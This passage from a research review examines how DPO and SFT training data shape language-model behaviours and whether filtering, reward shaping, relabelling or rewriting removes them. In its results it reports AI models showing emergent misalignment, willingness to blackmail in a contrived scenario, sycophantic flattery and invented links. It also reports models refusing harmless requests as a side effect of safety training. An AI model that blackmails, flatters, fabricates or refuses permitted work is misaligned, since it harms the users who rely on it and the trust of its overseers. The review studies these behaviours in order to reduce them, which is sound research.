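| | Ordinary DPO | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| | Filtering | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| | Reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
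| | Ordinary DPO | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| | Filtering | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| | Reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

At these settings, reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses for every model, and accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO. But the models answered harmless requests 4 to 18 percentage points less often than after ordinary DPO, and three of the four answered fewer of them than before DPO.

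Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which they say comes closest to refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, but filtering looks at least as good in their figures. Filtering cut the rate of harmful responses by a quarter to three-quarters and reduced answers to harmless requests by no more than five points. Reward shaping is the better choice for a developer who needs very few harmful responses and can accept more unnecessary refusals.

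Filtering also reduced harmful responses below their level before DPO in all four models, although by only 0.1 points for Llama 8B. This is more than Bhalla and colleagues' account would suggest, since they describe filtering as a way to block learning and reward shaping as a way to go further. The likely reason is that many of the remaining pairs teach refusal, and these had more influence once the opposing pairs were gone. In the ten-pair example, dropping seven of the eight pairs that favour length would likewise make w negative.

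The results don't show how the trade-off varies with model size. The team tried four strengths of reward shaping on the two smallest models and reports the strongest, λ = −5, for both. For the two larger models, it reports only λ = −2. At that setting, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4 points on harmless requests and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 12, but the team trained those two models on different preference data.

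Activation steering gave mixed results. Steering the chosen responses reduced harmful responses to 5.9% for the Llama 8B model but only to 17.9% for the 70B model. Steering the rejected responses reduced the larger model's rate to 8.8%. Steering the chosen responses also made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the trained model, perhaps because the model learned to work around the intervention. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of these results.

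### How the effect grows with the dose

A developer who finds that some safety data helps will want to know how much to add. Suppose two slices contain similar prompts, one always favouring refusal and the other always favouring compliance. If a share p of the pairs favours refusal, a fully trained Bradley–Terry model gives refusals a margin of

ln( p / (1 − p) )

At 10%, 30% and 50% refusal pairs, the margin is −2.2, −0.8 and 0. The margin changes smoothly, but accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher, would stay at 0% until the share of refusal pairs reaches 50% and then jump to 100%. The same reward model can therefore seem to respond gradually or abruptly, depending on whether the auditor measures margins or accuracy. On real test sets, the margin crosses zero at different shares for different prompts, which makes the accuracy curve less steep.

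If the model can tell the slices' prompts apart, the slices needn't conflict. The model can learn to refuse one kind of request and answer the other, and after that, more safety pairs add little.

Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models give three points on such a curve, because the harmless part makes up 0%, 27% or 100% of their training data. On two tests of refusal, the 27% mix scored at different distances between the helpful-only and harmless-only models: 86% of the way to harmless-only on XSTest's dangerous prompts, but 43% on RewardBench's dangerous requests. The total amount of data also differed between the three conditions, and three points can't show whether there is a sudden jump between them.

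Varying the number of swapped labels shows the effect of relabelling in finer steps. In Movva and colleagues' experiment, safety accuracy rose from well below chance to well above it as they swapped the labels on more LMArena pairs, up to the limit of 1,000.

Chaduvula and colleagues varied the amount of data but kept the method the same. With a quarter of their pairs, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model hallucinated on 5.0% of test prompts. With half, it hallucinated on 1.2%, and the full dataset gave no further reduction. The extra data may have stopped helping, or the rate may have been too close to zero to fall much further. The full dataset gave 0.8% in the team's main experiment, so differences this small are probably noise.

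Reward shaping adds a term to the reward, and the strength of that term can be adjusted. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make Llama more playful. As they increased the strength, playfulness, as rated by a language model, rose steadily and accuracy fell roughly linearly, so a developer could choose a trade-off between the two fairly predictably.

Sycophancy responded much less. On a set of 15 sycophancy tests, increasing the strength only brought the model back to about its level before DPO, and very large values mainly reduced accuracy. DPO had raised flattery about physics from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale. Strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 gave ratings of 2.17, 2.09, 2.09 and 1.80, so even the strongest setting undid less than half of the increase. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that, apart from examples about physics, the preference data contains too few clear examples of sycophancy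 for the method to work on.

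## When removing the responsible data leaves the behaviour in place

Deleting data can fail more completely than reward shaping did with flattery about physics. In several experiments, researchers removed the examples that seemed responsible for a behaviour, retrained the model and found the behaviour almost unchanged. The broadest study is *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), by Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. It used SFT, so its training data were single responses rather than preference pairs.

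### Seven behaviours and 25,000 examples

Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage on 100 billion tokens of maths, code, instructions and reasoning. It had not yet gone through SFT. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they took a 1% sample of the model's official SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on it.

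They picked seven behaviours that set the fine-tuned model apart from the mid-trained one:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers in line with the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

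Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour. Rosser and Lee then ranked every training example for each behaviour in four ways. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read and rated the examples. A probe, trained to separate invented responses that strongly showed the behaviour from ones that showed the opposite, scored the examples' activations. An activation method adapted from Xiao and Aranguri's ranked examples higher if SFT had shifted the model's activations on them in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The fourth method was EK-FAC, an influence function.

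EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable one layer at a time. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. But the gradient of one token's loss for that layer is always a product, δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. This suggests the approximation

H ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of δδᵀ

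The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of A multiplies the whole of S. Each factor has only 17 million entries, and inverting the two separately gives the inverse of their product. The approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error by keeping the directions given by the eigenvectors of A and S and measuring the curvature along each one from the actual gradients.

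### A control with a known answer

Before using the four methods on the seven behaviours, Rosser and Lee checked that the methods could find data known to be harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. SFT on this mix caused emergent misalignment, meaning the model also behaved badly outside finance. They then removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained.

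| Ranking method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so EK-FAC's lead of 1.8 points over random removal is only about one standard error. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method, yet left twice as much misalignment. The bad examples it missed may have been the ones that contributed most to the misalignment, but one run per method isn't enough to establish that.

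Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC did much better on a similar mix, where it matched a safety classifier. The choice of target may explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by how far its alignment score was from the average for the same question, so anything common to all the answers cancelled out. Rosser and Lee computed influence on a set of target queries, apparently without such a contrast.

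The control was also much easier than the main experiment because half the data was bad, all of it came from one source, and it was all about money. A method that finds such a block may still miss a habit scattered through thousands of ordinary answers.

### Targeted and random deletion

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, and then the top 25%, and compared the retrained models with ones that had lost the same number of random examples. Targeted removal rarely reduced the behaviour more than random removal did, especially at 10%. The clear exception was refusal, which fell whether they used the probe or the judge to select examples. Removal using the probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so the training run had probably failed. For the habit of presenting both sides, they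 also removed data in increasing amounts, and the behaviour declined at about the same rate whether they selected examples with the judge or at random.

The most surprising case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples, roughly 50, contain similar wording. Removing the judge's top 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase less. However, the judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, so those 2,500 may not have included all 50. Deleting the 300 or so examples that contain the word "feeling" would be a more direct test.

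Rosser and Lee also edited the data by removing the asterisks that mark bold type, but after retraining, the share of answers with bold type did not fall. That measure can miss a partial effect because it counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with 20. The edited examples presumably also kept their headings and lists, which often accompany bold type in the model's earlier training text. By contrast, when Bhalla and colleagues left formatting tokens out of DPO training, formatting returned almost to its level before DPO. They were only trying to block what DPO had added to a model that was already an assistant, which may be easier than keeping bold type out of an assistant entirely.

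In another test, the researchers trained the adapter on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold type and validating feelings were weaker, and refusals did not increase. When the researchers added the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusals increased again. Removing these examples had weakened the behaviour, so the two results together are better causal evidence than either alone.

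These results all come from SFT with one small adapter, on 1% of the data, in one model family. Only 49% of the adapter's answers counted as usable, compared with 98% for the official SFT model and 14.5% for the mid-trained model, so each behaviour score partly measures whether the model answered the question at all. Preference data may be easier to filter, because each pair isolates what differs between two responses. In Goodfire's DPO experiment on OLMo 2, removing the top-ranked pairs did reduce harmful compliance, but that behaviour also concerned refusals, the one thing Rosser and Lee could filter.

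### Was the behaviour already there?

Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT elicited most of these behaviours instead of teaching them. On this hypothesis, mid-training had already given the model one or more assistant characters, each with its own habits. SFT on almost any assistant data makes the model adopt such a character more consistently, along with its habits. Deleting the examples that show one habit would then do little to remove it, because the remaining examples still elicit the same character. This fits with earlier work, which *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) summarises as showing that alignment training selects a default assistant persona from the many that a pretrained model can simulate.

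The coding-only result is the best evidence for the hypothesis, since programming solutions contain very little politics. The hypothesis is also plausible because mid-training included Tulu 3 data that Ai2 later reused in its SFT mix.

To test the idea more directly, the researchers made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay, ", which was already a common opening for it. This brought its behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's overall and closed the gap entirely for some behaviours. A clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that were weaker after coding-only training. The researchers then cut off responses just before a behaviour appeared and had both the mid-trained model and the official SFT model continue them. Most behaviours also appeared in the mid-trained model's continuations, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to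 be new to the SFT model.

Validating feelings is therefore a problem for the hypothesis, because if SFT taught this behaviour and few examples contain it, deleting those examples should have removed it. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that they could filter out only one of the two behaviours that SFT seems to have taught.

They also repeated part of the experiment starting from OLMo 3 before mid-training. This version almost never gave a usable answer, but after four times as much training it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better from this starting point, particularly for validating feelings at 10%, as the hypothesis predicts. But the models with less of the behaviour were often worse assistants too, so some of the improvement may come from weaker training.

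Redundancy is another explanation, and it doesn't require the behaviour to exist beforehand. Paulo and colleagues found that SFT on a random 5% of their bad career advice, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than SFT on all 5,900. Deleting the most influential fifth leaves 16 times that many examples, so it is unsurprising that misalignment fell by only five points. The ranking was still informative, because when they trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth about 20 points lower.

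The redundancy and elicitation explanations can both be true. Redundancy alone doesn't easily explain the liberal lean after coding-only training, unless the coding examples carry some faint signal of it. Rosser and Lee mention that possibility and say that more work is needed to confirm their own account.

### Replacing a response instead of deleting it

If the rest of the data can sustain a behaviour, an auditor may have to add evidence against it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model shows a behaviour at the rate

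n / (n + m + 50)

where n is the number of training examples that show it and m the number that show the opposite. With n = 1,000 and m = 0, the rate is 95%. Deleting 600 of the examples lowers it only to 89%. Rewriting the same 600 to show the opposite lowers it to 38%.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports this kind of gap in a second model family. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash by SFT on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying which model had written the responses. Two of the traits they studied were disbelief that the year was 2026 and willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses came from OLMo's original SFT data.

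This rules out the simplest form of elicitation, in which any assistant data would bring out the same character, because the responses helped determine which traits appeared. The traits also did not all vary together, since a third, distress after repeated criticism, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on who had written the responses.

For 734 prompts, either model's response mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts entirely had almost no effect. Blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 prompts involving role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour "leaks in" when the examples disappear. A model with no examples about dates has to generalise from the other Gemini responses, whereas a model with replacement responses can copy those instead. The team could not say whether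 the leak came from a general character or from milder examples of the same trait.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of change on the same examples. They trained four models by SFT on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to measure each example's influence on 300 such questions, then selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They deleted a set, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced the responses with stock phrases. After each change, they retrained with the data in the same order.

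Deletion and doubling had small, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and stronger weights did not help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
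| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect in most cases, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though deleting those same examples achieved little. A failed deletion is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is wrong. The effect of rewriting generally grew as the number of examples rose from 800 to 3,200, while the effect of deletion followed no clear pattern.

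On OLMo 2 1B, influence scores were also more useful for choosing which examples to rewrite than gradient similarity or a probe for unanswerable questions. Many of the probe's top-ranked examples probably contained abstentions already, which left little to rewrite.

The models became more cautious in general. For OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the discouraging examples lowered precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) from 77% to 68%, while overall accuracy stayed at 70%. These figures imply that the model's abstentions on answerable questions rose from about 11% to 24%. Luo and colleagues call this side effect minor, but the extra mistakes cancelled out the extra correct abstentions.

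They repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo 2 7B. Rewriting the encouraging examples as refusals raised the score on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts from 79% to 88% but lowered the XSTest score from 52% to 25%, a drop the researchers attribute to refusals of harmless requests. Rewriting the same examples as agreement to help lowered the score on HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, from 84% to 42%. Deleting the examples changed the HarmBench score by less than two points.

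In preference data, swapping a pair's labels is the closest equivalent to rewriting, because the pair already contains an alternative response. However, nobody wrote that response to correct the behaviour.

### Four narrow behaviours in Dolci

These failures also occur in DPO. Four of the behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues predicted from the Dolci preference data were tied to particular kinds of prompt: flattery about physics, odd fan fiction, recognising benchmarks and inventing links on sensitive topics. They tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning each one during DPO, and report only the best intervention for each. All four behaviours declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Picking the best of several attempts makes success look more likely than it is, so the three unclear results are worse than they seem.

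To remove the fan fiction, the team searched the text for telltale patterns and filtered out the matching pairs. DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data from OLMo's training pipeline. Their explanation, which resembles Rosser and Lee's, is that the model had already learned the behaviour and DPO on other, related pairs amplified it.

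Dolci's general preference for compliance over refusal could produce the same result, since the rejected responses in the fan fiction pairs were refusals. Deleting one small cluster leaves all the other pairs that favour compliance. Removing those pairs and measuring the fan fiction behaviour again would test this.

One explanation for why flattery remains is the shortage of sycophantic examples outside physics. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that their approach treats each concept as independent, whereas flattery about physics combines a subject with a manner of answering. An intervention against flattery in general may miss this combination, and one aimed at physics may affect good physics answers.

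### What seems to make a behaviour removable

None of these studies was designed to compare behaviours that disappear when the responsible data is removed with those that persist. They differ in models, training methods and amounts of data, so any general rule is an inference from a few cases. Three properties seem to make a behaviour easier to remove.

Deletion seems to work best when a few examples teach the behaviour and the rest do not. Verbatim memorisation is close to the ideal case, because a model learns a passage mostly from copies of that passage. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk lowered memorisation by 41% to 50% on two datasets, while removing a random 10% changed it by at most 7%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The phrase about valid feelings shows that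 rarity isn't enough, because few examples contained the words but other data may have taught the model to respond that way.

Removing data also seems to work better if the model lacked the behaviour before the training stage in question. Refusal fits this pattern, since neither the "Okay" opening nor coding-only SFT brought it out. The clearest example is from pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data, and for their largest models this set back learning in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. But removal may also work when the model already had the behaviour. According to one theory of emergent misalignment, bad advice activates a harmful character that the model already contains, yet deleting that advice in Rosser and Lee's control still removed the misalignment.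 The ordinary conversations that remained did not bring the character out. Whether the remaining data elicits the behaviour may therefore matter more than whether the model is capable of it.

The third property is how easily the behaviour can be separated from other traits. Invented links are fairly distinct from the rest of an answer, and a program can count them. Presenting both sides is harder to separate from the general manner of a helpful assistant, and removing every example with that manner would leave little to train on. The evidence is weakest for this property, because the number of relevant examples also varied between behaviours.

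An auditor can check two of these properties before starting a full set of deletion runs. Sampling from the starting model, with a short opening to put it in an assistant's role if necessary, shows whether the behaviour is already there. Training once on an unrelated slice, such as coding problems, shows whether other data brings it out. If either test produces the behaviour, replacing responses or swapping labels is probably a better first experiment than deletion.
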